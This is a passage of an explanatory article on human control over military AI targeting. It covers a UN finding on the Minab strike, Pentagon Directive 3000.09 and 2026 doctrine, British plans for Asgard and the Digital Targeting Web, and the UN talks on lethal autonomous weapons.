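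The UN mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in court. A careless mistake can breach the duty to take precautions without making anyone guilty of a war crime, which usually requires intent or, on some views, recklessness.

### American policy

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every target. Because the directive applies to weapons, its reviews largely exclude planning systems that recommend targets to a headquarters. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons.

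The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, without announcing the change. According to The Straits Times, the document says a human in the loop currently initiates actions, and it describes a future shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop instead. It also says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

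The same doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and says that automation does not replace human thinking. It holds commanders responsible for complying with the law of war, whatever tools they use, so a commander remains responsible for a target even if the doctrine's faster "sensor to shooter cycle" leaves too little time to check it. The doctrine also calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them.

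Under the doctrine, AI is expected to confirm information by comparing data from several platforms. This will help only if the platforms do not all depend on the same old record. On 25 June the Pentagon announced new AI tools to turn intelligence into options for commanders more quickly, and said the system would not select or strike targets autonomously.

### British plans

British policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in selecting and attacking targets. By June 2026, ministers were re-examining the principle that humans should always choose the targets, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop but that the military must be able to remove that person when required. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026)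 quotes a defence official arguing that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop".

Reports in November 2026 described British plans as "autonomous by default, human by exception". Taken literally, the phrase would reverse the position Carns had described, in which removing the person was the exception. The government's public wording did not change. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reported in December that the defence minister Luke Pollard, in a parliamentary answer, still promised context-appropriate human involvement and said that humans must remain responsible for the use of force.

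In January 2026, Britain's Ministry of Defence named 26 companies that will develop decision-support tools for Asgard, an army programme to find and strike targets faster, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026). The ministry is also building a Digital Targeting Web to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces. It planned a first working version for 2026 and delivery in 2027.

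*The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a November 2026 paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes eight key recommendations on matters such as funding, skills, common standards and realistic exercises. None specifically addresses whether the person approving a target could recognise an outdated record. Exercise organisers could test this by planting some false entries in the target data.

### The UN talks and decision support

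A group of government experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has negotiated for years over lethal autonomous weapons. Davidovic reports that the group's draft text of December 2025 calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Countries have since agreed to prepare an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons, but they have not decided its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Britain joined the consensus, although it had previously considered existing law sufficient.

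A Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, according to War on the Rocks. These were reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon operating without human involvement.

But the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets. A system that recommends a target to an officer falls outside their scope as long as the officer's choice counts as selecting the target. A treaty could therefore ban or restrict drones that choose their own targets without regulating the software that selects the evidence for a human-approved missile strike.

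Other international texts cover decision support but do not bind states. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI by October 2024. Its recommendations include training people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and avoid automation bias. Such training could teach an officer to question a recommendation, but the officer would still need a recent picture of the site to know that it was a school.
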